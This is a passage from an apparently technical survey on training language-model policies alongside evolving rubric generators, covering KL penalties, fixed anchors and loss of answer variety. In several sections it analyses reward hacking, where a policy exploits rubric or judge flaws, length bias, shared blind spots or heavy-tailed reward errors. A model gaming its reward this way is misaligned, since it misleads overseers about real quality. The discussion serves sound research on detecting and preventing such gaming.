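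The way the trainer computes the penalty has the opposite effect. EvoLM and RACE estimate it one token at a time as $u-1-\log u$, where $u$ is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. Averaged over the policy's tokens, this estimate equals the KL divergence. Its average gradient, however, is that of the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, which grows without limit as the policy's probability for something the reference would write approaches zero. If each answer in the burn example were a single token, and ignoring normalization, training at $\beta=0.001$ would settle at about 200 to 1 instead of $e^{100}$ to 1. The better-scoring answer would still get 99.5% of the probability when the scores differ by only 0.1.

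The gradient of a per-token penalty also leaves out how an early token makes later departures from the reference policy more likely, because the penalty measures only how unusual each token is given the text before it. When the policy learns an opening sentence that commits the answer to an unusual format, the gradient includes only the penalty on that sentence's own tokens.

### When the rubric changes

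The derivation assumes that the scores stay the same. In co-evolution they don't, so it matters whether the reference stays the same. Let $r_t$ be the scores under the rubric in round $t$, and suppose each round trains the policy all the way to its optimum. With a fixed reference $\pi_0$, the result after round $T$ is

$$\pi_T(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r_T(y)/\beta}$$

Only the latest rubric appears. If the trainer instead resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round, every round multiplies the previous result by a new exponential, and the exponents add up:

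$$\pi_T(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(y)+r_2(y)+\dots+r_T(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Take two equally likely answers again, with $\beta$ at 0.5. For five rounds, the rubric scores the first answer 0.1 higher. In the sixth round, the rubric generator corrects a mistake, and the rubric scores the second answer 0.1 higher.

| Round | Odds for the first answer, fixed reference | Odds for the first answer, reset each round |
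|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 2.72 |
| 6 (rubric reversed) | 0.82 | 2.23 |

Five rounds with resets give the same odds as a single round with $\beta$ at 0.1. Each round moves the policy only a little from its own starting point, but nothing limits the total change. The more serious problem for co-evolution appears in the sixth round, when the rubric is corrected. This also corrects the policy if the reference is fixed, but with resets the policy still prefers the wrong answer by more than two to one and needs another four rounds to return to even odds.

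Resetting can help because adding up old rubrics averages out their noise. Suppose the first answer is better by 0.1, and each rubric's estimate of the gap has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The latest rubric alone ranks the answers wrongly 31% of the time, while the sum of five rubrics does so 13% of the time. But the errors in these loops are unlikely to be independent. If every generation of rubrics has the same bias toward length, that bias adds up just as fast as a real difference in quality.

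DeepSeekMath's iterative version of GRPO, which retrains the reward model between rounds, resets the reference at the start of each round. Ding and colleagues use the base model with both adapters switched off, so their reference stays fixed. Li and colleagues also define the reference for the rubric generator as the base model.

With a penalty as weak as EvoLM's, though, a fixed reference probably behaves much like a reset one. The policy begins each phase with the weights from the last phase, and at $\beta=0.001$ the penalty barely pulls it back if the rubric stops rewarding something. The results from *RARE* are consistent with this, since about 90% of its late scripts still met criteria that the rubrics had dropped. This persistence is useful if the dropped criterion was a good one, but if it was a mistake, the reliable remedy is to restart from the original policy, which Wolf and colleagues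 found worked better than continuing from round to round.

### A second penalty, on the rubric generator

The rubric generator is a language model in training too, and it can also have a reference. In the lower bound from which Li and colleagues derive EvoLM's rubric reward, this penalty has a weight of 1 and the reward is $\log\sigma(m_R)$, where $m_R$ is the rubric's margin. Putting these into the formula for the optimum gives

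$$q^*(R\mid x)\propto p(R\mid x)\,\sigma(m_R)$$

This is Bayes' rule, where the prior is the starting model's probability for a rubric and the likelihood is the probability that the rubric assigns to the observed preference.

The rule is also very conservative. Margins lie between −1 and 1, and $\sigma(1)/\sigma(-1)$ is $e$, so one preference can't change the odds between two rubrics by more than a factor of 2.72. In the earlier rectangle example, rubric A had a margin of 0.1 and rubric B, which named the correct answer, had a margin of 0.8. According to the derivation, that preference should raise the odds of B over A by a factor of 1.31. Under the reward and penalty that Li and colleagues actually use, the optimal policy raises those odds by a factor of $e^{490}$.

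A single unchecked preference from the policy's own training history seems to warrant a factor of about 1.31, but the practical version treats it as close to certain. The derivation therefore can't justify the training that took place. Still, a generator that moved as little as the theory implies might never have learned to write specific criteria, so the theory isn't obviously the better guide.

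The rubrics' format gives a rough test of how well the penalty keeps the generator close to the untrained model. That model usually writes valid rubrics, so a strong penalty should keep them valid. Yet without the format reward, validity fell sharply, from above 85% to 23% by one of Li and colleagues' accounts. If the penalty can't preserve the format, it is unlikely to preserve subtler qualities such as a sensible balance of criteria.

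EvoRubrics has two KL penalties, both with $\beta$ at 0.0001. One compares the policy's answers with the base model's, and the other compares the generator's rubrics with the base model's. The generator's learning rate is a quarter of the policy's, which probably restrains the generator more than its penalty does.

In EvoLM and RACE, both roles share one set of weights, so the KL penalty can miss a kind of change that wouldn't occur with two separate models. The trainer measures divergence only on the text that the model is currently learning to write, which during a policy phase is answers. If learning to write better answers also changes how the model writes rubrics, the penalty doesn't reflect that change until the next rubric phase, which in EvoLM can be 50 steps later. By then the policy has trained on the altered rubrics. In the EvoLM rerun in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy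 and Rubric*, the share of valid rubrics rose from 70% at step 200 to 99% at step 600, then fell to 82% by step 1,000. Interference between the roles could explain the fall, but so could the rubric training itself. Measuring divergence on a few rubric prompts during policy phases, and on a few ordinary questions during rubric phases, would catch these changes with little extra compute.

### What a reference can't correct

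Even a strong penalty would only keep a model similar to its reference, which is not necessarily right. If the starting model recommends butter for burns, a policy that keeps doing so has a divergence of zero, and the penalty makes the error harder to train away.

For rubrics, the size of the divergence also depends little on how serious the mistake is. Suppose the untrained generator would write "warns against ice" and the trained one writes "recommends ice". If the reference gave the changed word a probability of 1%, always choosing it adds $\log 100$, or 4.6, to the divergence. At $\beta=0.001$, this lowers the reward by 0.0046 points. A harmless change of style that adds 0.05 per token over a 200-token rubric lowers it by 0.01, more than twice as much. For the rectangle question, "the answer is 128" and "the answer is 144" receive the same penalty if the reference gives them equal probability.

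The KL penalty may leave in place the mistakes that most need correcting. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. When both start from the same model, the reference policy already has those blind spots, so the policy incurs no penalty for keeping them. Ding and colleagues similarly warn that their own method, which trains both sides from one base model, may amplify the biases the two share. A penalty toward that base model can at best slow the amplification.

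### The reference as something to compare with

Besides limiting how far the policy moves, a frozen copy of it can help choose the rubric's criteria. EvoRubric, by Guan and colleagues, uses one to screen criteria, and OnlineRubrics, by Rezaei and colleagues, uses one to find out what has changed. At each training step of OnlineRubrics, the prompt is answered by both the current policy and a "control" policy, which is either the reference policy or the policy from the previous step. Then o3-mini compares the answers in eight pairs and turns differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. About eight criteria remain after deduplication, and these are added to a human-written rubric for that update.

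Unlike EvoLM's temporal contrast, the comparison doesn't assume that the newer answer is better. The instructions tell o3-mini that one answer comes from a trained model and the other from a baseline, and ask it to look for good qualities in either and for signs of reward hacking. If the trained policy has picked up a bad habit, comparing its answer with the baseline's exposes the habit, and the new criteria can reward answers that avoid it. This relies heavily on o3-mini to judge which differences are improvements.

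Rezaei and colleagues support the idea with a bound. Suppose an ideal rubric exists and the actual one lacks some of its criteria. The policy gradients from the two rubrics then differ by at most the total weight of the missing criteria times a factor for the typical size of the policy's gradient vectors. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. They assume that every new criterion belongs in the ideal rubric and that the judge applies it correctly. If o3-mini invents a requirement, the gradient gets worse, and the bound doesn't cover that case.

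Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained separately on everyday prompts and on expert science problems. The table gives win rates on three benchmarks and accuracy on GPQA. The first three score columns come from the everyday training and the last two from the science training.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Expert problems | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
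| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Human rubric only | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 36.2 |
| Plus criteria from single reference answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 57.1 | 33.6 |
| Plus comparisons with the reference | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 61.0 | 37.6 |
| Plus comparisons with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

(In their text, Rezaei and colleagues credit the reference version with 55.0 on AlpacaEval, but their table gives it 54.0.)

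Comparing two answers clearly works better than reading one. The third and fourth rows both use answers from the reference policy, and the comparison raises every score by 2 to 6 points. The source of the second answer matters much less. The previous-step version scores higher on seven of the nine measures that Rezaei and colleagues report, mostly by a point or less, but 4.5 points lower on the expert problems. A policy from one step ago is practically the same model, so those comparisons are between two samples from one policy, which is close to what GPT-4.1 does in DR Tulu. The reference therefore doesn't seem essential here, at least over three passes through the data. It might matter more in a longer run, where a bad habit could spread to all of the current answers and comparing them would no longer reveal it.

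Most of the improvement in the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate seems to come from longer answers. Training with the human rubric raised that rate by 16 points but did not change the length-controlled rate. With comparisons, the gains over the untrained model are 24 or 25 points on the ordinary rate and 2 or 3 on the length-controlled one.

The new criteria could easily contribute to this, because they all have positive weights. For a prompt requesting an economical way to make a particular chemical from glyoxal, the human rubric has 51 positive points and several penalties, including one of 10 points for proposing a geometrically impossible molecule. Comparisons with the reference added 13 criteria meant to catch gaming of the rubric, worth another 43 points in total. One rewards a concise answer, but others reward reaction monitoring, purification, an alternative route and advice on scaling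 up. Since the score is a share of the total positive weight, the new criteria reduce the penalty for an impossible molecule, one of the most important in the rubric, from 0.20 to 0.11.

OnlineRubrics did much worse when Ding and colleagues ran it as a baseline for EvoRubrics. On the hard portion of HealthBench, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with OnlineRubrics earned 8% of the available points, compared with 28% for fixed reference rubrics and 22% for the untrained model. With 8 billion parameters, the two methods were nearly equal, at 37.7% for OnlineRubrics and 38.3% for the fixed rubrics. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once and trained the baseline with the same settings as their own policy. The learning rate was four times the one Rezaei and colleagues used, and the KL coefficient was probably a hundredth of theirs. The smaller model's low score may be due as much to those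 settings as to the method.

### When rare errors are enormous

In theory, a KL penalty can fail however carefully someone sets it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true usefulness plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls off slowly, some policies can collect an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

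Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of the reward's error on an answer exceeding $t$ is $1/t^2$. Errors above one million then have a probability of $10^{-12}$ under the reference. A new policy writes such answers 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference. Its average reward rises by at least 1,000, but it is no more useful, since 99.9% of its answers are the same as before. Its divergence is only about $0.001\times\log(10^{9})$, or 0.02, so the penalty fails to prevent this change at almost any value of $\beta$. If the chance of a large error fell as $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change would have a divergence of about 1,000, and the penalty could prevent it.

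Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty leads to optimal policies with arbitrarily high usefulness. They searched for extreme rewards in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails, though they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

Heavy-tailed errors aren't the ones to worry about with rubrics, because no answer can score above 1. GRPO also caps the advantage at 2.65 in a group of eight. But the reassuring result doesn't carry over, because it needs a reward that keeps rising with usefulness, and a rubric score stops at 1 however much better the answer could be. Even a bounded error can do damage when $\beta$ is 0.001. At that value, an exploit worth 0.1 points offsets the penalty for a divergence of 100, so the policy could regularly give an answer that the reference would write once in $e^{100}$ attempts.

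### Training without the penalty

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested dropping the KL penalty in GRPO with rubric rewards. Beyond a certain amount of training, the version without the penalty did better. On some of the grading guidelines, including whether a solution was detailed and specific, only the version with the penalty got worse as training continued.

The KL penalty is meant to prevent deterioration, so its association with deterioration is odd. One possible explanation is saturation. When all the answers in a group get the same score, only the penalty still affects the policy, and it pulls the policy back toward its starting answers. EvoLM and RACE would have less of this problem because they leave such groups out of the policy update. The paper also didn't train the rubrics alongside the policy. With a changing rubric, the penalty might matter more, because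 it limits drift, or less, because the rubric could respond to drift itself.

No co-evolution paper appears to have tested how the KL coefficient $\beta$ affects training. EvoLM, EvoRubrics and RACE each ran experiments that varied parts of their design, but none varied this coefficient. A useful experiment would run the same loop with $\beta$ at 0, 0.001 and 0.1 for several times the usual number of steps, with an independent judge scoring the answers throughout training.

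The answer would have some practical value, because using a reference means keeping a second 8-billion-parameter model in memory and running it over every token of up to 512 long answers per step. Only EvoRubrics avoids the extra copy, since switching off its adapters turns the model being trained back into the reference.

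## Fixed standards outside the loop

A reference policy keeps a model close to where it started, but it contains no information about which of two answers is better. To correct a rubric that rewards the wrong thing, a co-evolving system needs evidence about quality that training can't change, such as a ranking, an expert's rubric or a recorded outcome. EvoLM's "newer is better" labels are not evidence of this kind, because the policy produces both answers in the pair. The evidence also has to apply to the answers the policy writes now. A ranking of old answers about burns doesn't help judge advice on blisters if none of those answers mentions blisters.

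### Ranked answers

DynamicRubric's separation reward is the same for a criterion and for its reverse. To settle the direction, *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* uses a stored list of seven answers to the same prompt, ranked from best to worst. The generator reads eight answers from the current policy and writes a rubric. The judge then applies that rubric to the seven ranked answers, which the generator never sees. If $S_i$ is the score of the answer ranked $i$th, the anchor reward is a weighted sum over all pairs in the list:

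$$R_{\text{anchor}}=\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\log\sigma(S_i-S_j),\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{2^{1-i}}{j-i}$$

Each term compares two ranked answers. Before weighting, it is −0.31 if the better answer scores 1 and the worse one 0, −0.69 if they tie, and −1.31 if the scores are reversed. The weights $w_{ij}$ are largest at the top of the list and for neighboring answers. The comparison between the first and second answers has a weight of 1, and the one between the sixth and seventh has 1/32. The six comparisons that involve the best answer carry 55% of the total weight.

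Suppose the top answers about a burn recommend running water and the bottom ones don't. A criterion that credits running water ranks the top answers above the bottom ones, so it earns a higher anchor reward than a criterion that credits leaving it out, which reverses the order. The ranked answers are hidden from the generator so that it can't simply describe the best one.

In the ablation, the generator was trained with each reward alone and with both together. The table gives the generator's accuracy on three of the six evaluator benchmarks and its average over all six.

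| Reward for the generator | JudgeBench | AEOLLM | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.4 | 17.8 | 12.0 | 37.8 |
| Ranked answers only | 50.0 | 38.8 | 20.7 | 52.7 |
| Separation only | 56.1 | 47.3 | 27.7 | 56.9 |
| Both | 57.4 | 51.2 | 28.0 | 58.1 |

Adding the ranked answers to the separation reward raised the average by only 1.2 points, and more than half of that came from AEOLLM. The ablation measured how well each generator's rubrics rank stored answers but did not involve training a policy with them, so it doesn't show that a policy could do without the anchor. If the rubrics slightly favored long answers, benchmark accuracy would hardly change, but a policy in training could exploit that preference on every prompt.

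The ranked lists come from Nectar, a public dataset associated with Starling-7B, a model trained with reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A language model therefore almost certainly ranked the answers. Training can't alter these rankings, but they reflect another model's preferences, including any bias toward length or polish, rather than a human standard. The rankings in the LMSYS-Chat-1M benchmark also come from Nectar, so that column partly measures agreement with the same ranker. The anchor added only 0.3 points there, which suggests that the generator did not gain mainly by learning the ranker's preferences.

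The researchers had about 24,000 usable prompts, each with at least seven ranked answers. Scoring these answers nearly doubles the grading in the rubric phase, from eight answers per rubric to 15. The larger problem is that the stored answers don't improve. As the policy gets stronger, its answers will differ from one another in ways that the stored ones don't, and a criterion that scores all seven stored answers alike gets the same anchor reward whichever direction it pushes the policy. Tencent uses a model trained with DynamicRubric in WeChat Search, and the researchers describe refreshing the ranked answers there to correct the direction, which requires someone to supply new rankings for as long as training continues.

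### Reference rubrics

Ding and colleagues use the expert-written rubrics that come with HealthBench's 4,000 training prompts as references in the generator's similarity and constructiveness rewards. The policy's reward comes only from generated rubrics, so the experts' criteria affect the policy indirectly, through the generator.

The table shows how Qwen3-4B did with and without the references. The first two columns give the share of available points, and the last gives the share of instructions for which the model met every constraint.

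| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench, hard portion | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.48 | 56.04 | 47.76 |
| After fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning | 23.75 | 45.67 | 38.76 |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.75 | 42.16 | 32.50 |
| Co-evolution with references | 36.64 | 60.50 | 53.92 |
| Co-evolution without references | 34.00 | 41.70 | 34.47 |

Without references, the policy still gained more than 11 points on HealthBench, but it ended about 14 points below the untrained model on RaR-Medicine and 13 below on FollowBench. An obvious explanation is that the policy learned to satisfy the loop's own rubrics at the expense of performance elsewhere.

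The second and third rows make that explanation doubtful. Most of the decline came before reinforcement learning, when Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the model on answers from DeepSeek-R1. On RaR-Medicine, fine-tuning lowered the score by 10.4 points, and the unanchored loop lowered it by another 4.0, about as much as training on the fixed references did. Co-evolution with references recovered all the points lost in fine-tuning, which neither part achieved alone. Perhaps changing the rubrics keeps the policy from overfitting to one list, while the references keep the changes sensible.

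Each row is a single run, so a difference like 34.47 versus 32.50 means very little. The gaps of nearly 20 points between the two co-evolution rows are harder to attribute to chance, but some of the measurements look unstable. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored only 23.89 on FollowBench, half the score of the smaller model. After training on the fixed references, the larger model scored 58.31, so the damage in the table may be specific to Qwen3-4B. Ding and colleagues tested the version without references only on the smaller model. They also used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge in both training and testing, so some of the HealthBench gains may come from exploiting that judge's mistakes.

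RubricBench has 1,147 pairs of answers with human preferences. The generator trained with references chose the preferred answer 51.9% of the time, and the one trained without references did so 51.0% of the time. The fine-tuned model had scored 50.7% before reinforcement learning, so neither generator improved by a clear margin.

On the safety questions, the generator without references scored 53.75% and the one with references scored 35.00%. The fine-tuned model had already scored 57.50%, so the generator without references mostly kept an ability that the other lost. Ding and colleagues suggest instead that the generator without references had drifted toward the safety concerns in its medical training data. The subset probably has only 80 pairs, since the scores are all close to multiples of 1/80. Still, the generator with references got 18 fewer pairs right than the fine-tuned model, which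 is a large enough drop to suggest that staying close to a medical reference can make a generator worse elsewhere.

A reference rubric also becomes outdated as the policy improves. The generator can earn the full similarity reward by copying the reference, but once the policy meets every criterion in it, the copy no longer separates the policy's responses. The separation reward then favors moving away from the reference, while the similarity reward favors staying close to it. Weighting the rewards equally doesn't strike the right balance, and experts would have to write harder references to remove the conflict.

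### A frozen model with a veto

EvoRubric sets its fixed standards without experts. Before training, the starting model writes two to eight base criteria for each prompt, and these never change. During training, a frozen copy of the same model checks every criterion that the generator proposes. It can reject a criterion that contradicts facts, is impossible to measure, repeats a base criterion, is trivial, rewards length or demands irrelevant formatting. Guan and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero, so the base criteria, this check and the frozen judge are the main constraints on the loop.

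An answer's reward is its score on the base criteria plus its score on the evolving ones, each between −1 and 1, minus any penalty for excessive length. The base criteria, like DR Tulu's permanent starting criteria, discourage the policy from dropping something it has learned, such as a warning against ice.

Removing the veto lowered the HealthBench score from 45.13 to 43.13 and the LLMEval-Med score from 53.75 to 47.81, below the untrained model's 49.25. On HealthBench alone, the veto would have looked like a minor refinement. Removing the stored list of evolved criteria lowered the HealthBench score by 2.9 points but the LLMEval-Med score by only 1.3.

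The annotators who audited the run without the veto also audited two runs with it. The table shows how many criteria they judged invalid, out of all those stored after each pass through the training data.

| Model | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, with veto | 2 of 185 | 4 of 199 | 8 of 177 | 8 of 157 |
| 14B, with veto | 2 of 167 | 3 of 191 | 7 of 170 | 6 of 139 |
| 8B, no veto | 18 of 149 | 32 of 132 | 52 of 157 | 75 of 192 |

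The veto keeps out most invalid criteria, but their share still rises from about 1% to 5% with the 8B model. Between the third and fourth passes, the number of invalid criteria stays at eight while the total falls by 20. An invalid criterion that gets past the veto can outlast many valid ones, because the system retires a stored criterion once all the answers satisfy it, and a policy probably comes to satisfy valid criteria sooner. The veto checks criteria only when the generator proposes them, so it doesn't remove invalid ones already in the list.

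The veto agreed with the annotators on 78.5% of its decisions for the 8B model, which seems low given that 95% of the stored criteria are valid. Both figures can be true if the veto errs mostly by rejecting good criteria. If the stored criteria are typical of those it accepts, at least 16% of the criteria the generator proposed were valid but rejected. Rejecting valid criteria is safer than accepting invalid ones, though it probably slows the discovery of useful criteria.

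A frozen copy keeps its knowledge during training but gains none, so it will probably miss mistakes that the generator inherited from the same starting model. Of the eight invalid criteria left in the 8B model's final list, four conflicted with medical facts. The 14B model's veto agreed with annotators slightly more often, at 81.2%, but the policy was also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better veto. Testing a veto from a different model family would be more useful.

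Guan and colleagues also tried base criteria written by experts. When the rubric stayed fixed throughout training, the model scored 41.83 on HealthBench with the experts' criteria and 38.89 with its own. With co-evolution, it scored 44.64 with the experts' criteria and 45.13 with its own, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The evolving criteria may have filled the gaps in the model's base rubrics, or the base rubrics may have mattered little once other criteria were available. None of the ablations removed the base rubrics, so their value as an anchor is unmeasured.

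### Rewarding criteria that predict correct answers

Some tasks have answers that can be checked by a program or against a reference. RLCER, which Guan and colleagues contrast with their own method, uses such tasks to train one model to solve problems and write grading criteria. It favors criteria whose verdicts correlate with whether the final answer is correct.

Take eight invented attempts at the rectangle question, four of which reach 144.

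| Criterion | Correct attempts that meet it | Wrong attempts that meet it | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the area with that of another rectangle | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | +0.5 |
| Has at least five steps | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Makes no such comparison | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | −0.5 |

All three criteria would earn the highest separation reward, because each splits the attempts four to four. The correlation shows which one is worth keeping. If the answer key is right, the correlation can't reward a shared mistake about the answer, whereas agreement between rubrics can.

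The correlation gives the generator no information when all eight attempts are correct or all are wrong. It can also favor a trait that results from correctness over one that causes it. A model may write more confidently when it has solved a problem, so "states the result without hedging" could correlate positively with correctness. Once that criterion counts toward the reward, the policy can learn to state wrong results just as confidently. In a co-evolving system, the next batch of attempts should reveal this, because the correlation disappears when confident wrong answers become common. A fixed rubric with that criterion would keep rewarding the confident tone.

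Ding and colleagues object that this kind of supervision confines the method to tasks with verifiable answers, where training could reward correctness directly. A rubric is still useful on such tasks if it can identify good steps in a failed attempt, or bad steps in one that succeeded by luck.

### When the rubric and the outcome disagree

That advantage is clearest in long tasks. In *SkillRubric*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents to answer questions about images, with up to 20 turns of zooming, searching the web and running code. It is hard to tell from the final answer which turns helped, so the system stores "skills", each with written guidance for the agent and a matching rubric that only the evaluator sees. GPT-5 mini judges the outcome, mostly by comparing the final answer with a reference answer, and this outcome check never changes.

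Comparing the rubric's verdict with the outcome suggests what needs revising.

| | Correct final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric met | No fault apparent | Rubric may be too lenient |
| Rubric not met | Rubric may be too strict | Guidance may be inadequate |

A single disagreement is weak evidence that the rubric needs to change. Suppose a question asks which building appears in a photograph, and the rubric requires independent evidence for the answer. An agent that guesses correctly will fail the rubric, but loosening it would be a mistake. GPT-5.5 therefore looks for repeated patterns before drafting a change.

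Jiang and colleagues never revise the guidance and the rubric at the same time. They first decide on the guidance, train the policy for ten more steps, and then apply the old and new rubrics to the same 128 stored attempts. The new rubric has to pass three tests:

- Its scores agree better with the outcomes than the old rubric's scores do.
- The lower end of the estimated improvement, from a one-sided 90% confidence bound, is no worse than −0.02.
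- The share of attempts that pass rises by at most 10 percentage points.

Using the same attempts makes it possible to tell a change in the rubric from a change in the policy. The average score in DecoEvo's comparison version could not separate the two. The limit on changes in the pass rate guards against rubrics that get easier. But it applies to each revision separately, so four revisions could raise the pass rate by 40 points without exceeding the limit.

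The tests also don't check the part of the reward that depends on how the evaluator divides credit among the turns responsible for meeting each criterion. The agreement test uses only the score for a whole attempt, so two rubrics could agree equally well with the outcomes but credit different turns.

The outcome also enters the policy's reward directly. If four of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an outcome advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. The rubric can add or subtract up to 2 for each turn, so a turn in a failed attempt can still have a positive advantage. The agent learns from partial progress this way, but a bad rubric can also outweigh a correct outcome.

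The table gives average success rates on eight benchmarks.

| What changes during training | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 13.58 | 25.49 |
| Policy and rubrics | 16.33 | 26.28 |
| Policy and guidance | 16.86 | 26.69 |
| Policy, rubrics and guidance | 17.88 | 28.79 |

Revising the rubrics helped both models, though revising the guidance helped slightly more. For Qwen3.5-9B, revising only the rubrics made almost no difference on the four benchmarks that also supplied training tasks (25.56 against 25.60), so the whole gain came from the other four. Jiang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per test task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

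### Court judgments and a validation set

*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the judgments in criminal cases as its fixed standard. An agent reads the facts of a case, searches four legal databases and predicts the relevant law, the charge and the prison term. The rubrics score the agent's search queries. For example, if a defendant borrows someone's phone and runs off with it, a search for the elements of fraud misses the main issue of whether the owner meant to give up the phone, which separates fraud from theft.

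The system sorts attempts at the same case into three levels: everything correct, only the prison term wrong, or the law or charge wrong. A language model compares the queries in a better and a worse attempt and proposes criteria that might explain the difference. The system tests these criteria on pairs of attempts it has set aside. It keeps the criteria that consistently score the better attempt's queries higher. After each round of policy training, it proposes more criteria from new attempts and tests the old and new ones together.

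The court's decision does not depend on the policy or the rubric, but luck can still strongly affect how two attempts are ranked. Even the finished policy predicted the exact prison term in only 22.1% of cases on one dataset and 25.6% on the other. When two attempts have the right law and charge but only one has the right term, that attempt may not have had better queries. Requiring a criterion to work across many pairs reduces this problem, at least for random errors.

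The set-aside pairs all come from attempts collected before reinforcement learning, and every round reuses them. A criterion about a subtle mistake that only a stronger policy makes may fail the test because it doesn't distinguish between these early attempts. A useless criterion that passed by luck will probably pass again if its wording and the pairs stay the same. Drawing new set-aside pairs from each updated policy would address both problems, and court judgments could provide the labels with no extra labeling work.

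Yang and colleagues use a separate set of validation cases to decide when to stop training. After each round, they score the policy's predictions on these cases with a metric that doesn't depend on the rubrics, and they stop when the improvement falls below a threshold. Because the cases aren't used to select criteria, the rubrics have little opportunity to overfit to them. The validation results can therefore show when further rounds have stopped helping, which rising rubric scores can't. However, the printed algorithm returns the newest policy when it stops, even if that policy did worse than the previous one. Keeping the best policy so far would make fuller use of the validation data.

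## Loss of variety in answers and rubrics

Ranked answers, reference rubrics and recorded outcomes can keep a rubric rewarding the right things, but they don't keep the answers or the criteria varied. Variety can disappear in three places. The answers can become alike (mode collapse), for example when all eight answers about a burn open with the same bulleted summary. The scores can become equal while the answers still differ, because every answer meets every criterion. And the rubric can contain redundant criteria, such as several that require advice on seeing a doctor but are worded slightly differently.

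Researchers often call all of these problems "collapse", but the problems need different remedies. For example, a sharper rubric can separate eight different answers that get the same score, but eight copies of one answer have no meaningful differences to score.

Each loss can also cause another. Suppose three criteria in a burn rubric amount to "says when to see a doctor". One added line meets all three, so the answers soon all get full marks. If all eight answers tie, the policy learns nothing from them. But if seven good answers tie and a bad one scores lower, all seven get the same positive advantage, whatever their form. If five of those are lists and two are paragraphs, the update reinforces lists more often, and lists become more common. A rubric generator that trains on these answers then has fewer differences to write criteria about, and may only reword the criteria it already has.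 No co-evolution paper appears to have tracked all three losses in one run, so the evidence for this loop comes from different runs.

### Equal scores under fixed alternation

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* has the best measurements of equal scores. Before building RACE, the researchers reran EvoLM's fixed alternation and tested five checkpoints on the same 100 prompts. They counted the groups in which all eight answers got exactly the same score. They also had Gemini 3.5 Flash look for redundant rubrics, in which meeting one criterion largely implies meeting another.

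| Step | Groups with identical scores | Redundant rubrics | Valid rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32% | 28% | 70% |
| 400 | 27% | 16% | 87% |
| 600 | 27% | 23% | 99% |
| 800 | 29% | 21% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 23% | 82% |

The share of groups with identical scores stayed between 27% and 32% through step 800, then reached 44%. With 100 prompts, the small changes before step 800 could easily be noise. The 15-point jump is probably real, though one late checkpoint isn't enough to tell whether it would have lasted. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the average benchmark score rose only from 60.8 to 61.0.

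Repeated criteria don't explain the jump, because redundancy was 23% at both step 600 and step 1,000. Badly formatted rubrics are also a poor explanation, because the share of valid rubrics rose by 29 percentage points between steps 200 and 600, while identical scores became only 5 points less common. Either the answers had become more alike or the criteria had become too easy for them, but the researchers didn't measure how similar the answers were in this rerun.

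Ties waste compute even when the trainer discards them and samples more prompts, as EvoLM's does. Filling a batch with 64 usable prompts would take about 88 prompts if 27% of groups tie and 114 if 44% do.

### Alike answers or a weak rubric

RACE tries to distinguish the two explanations by comparing the wording and meaning of the answers in each group that its scores fail to separate. It judges wording by the share of distinct three-word sequences. For meaning, a frozen encoder turns each answer into an embedding $z_i$ of length 1, and RACE averages the distance over all pairs of the $G$ answers:

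$$d_{\text{emb}}=\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-z_i^\top z_j\big)$$

RACE attributes the problem to the rubric unless both numbers are low. Eight answers that give the same advice in different words would therefore count as varied, and the generator would train on a pair with no real difference in content.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on chat prompts, using a reward model. Their measure of variety in wording rose from 0.413 to 0.497, while variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193. Because even exact copies can pass its wording threshold, RACE probably identified the rubric as the problem in nearly every group it set aside, but the RACE researchers don't report how often it did so.

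About a quarter of groups tied during RACE's own training. The share was 24.2% around step 50 and 22.4% around step 700, so RACE seems to have kept ties from becoming more common without making them much rarer. These figures are only roughly comparable with the 44% under fixed alternation, which comes from a fixed set of 100 prompts. In the groups that didn't tie, scores moved closer together, and their average standard deviation fell from about 0.096 to 0.082.

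Almost all of the tied groups had high scores, which fits a saturated rubric, but eight copies of one good answer would also tie at a high score. *RARE* offers more direct evidence of saturation. Its replacement criteria usually separated scripts that had all met the old ones, so the scripts differed in ways the old criteria missed.

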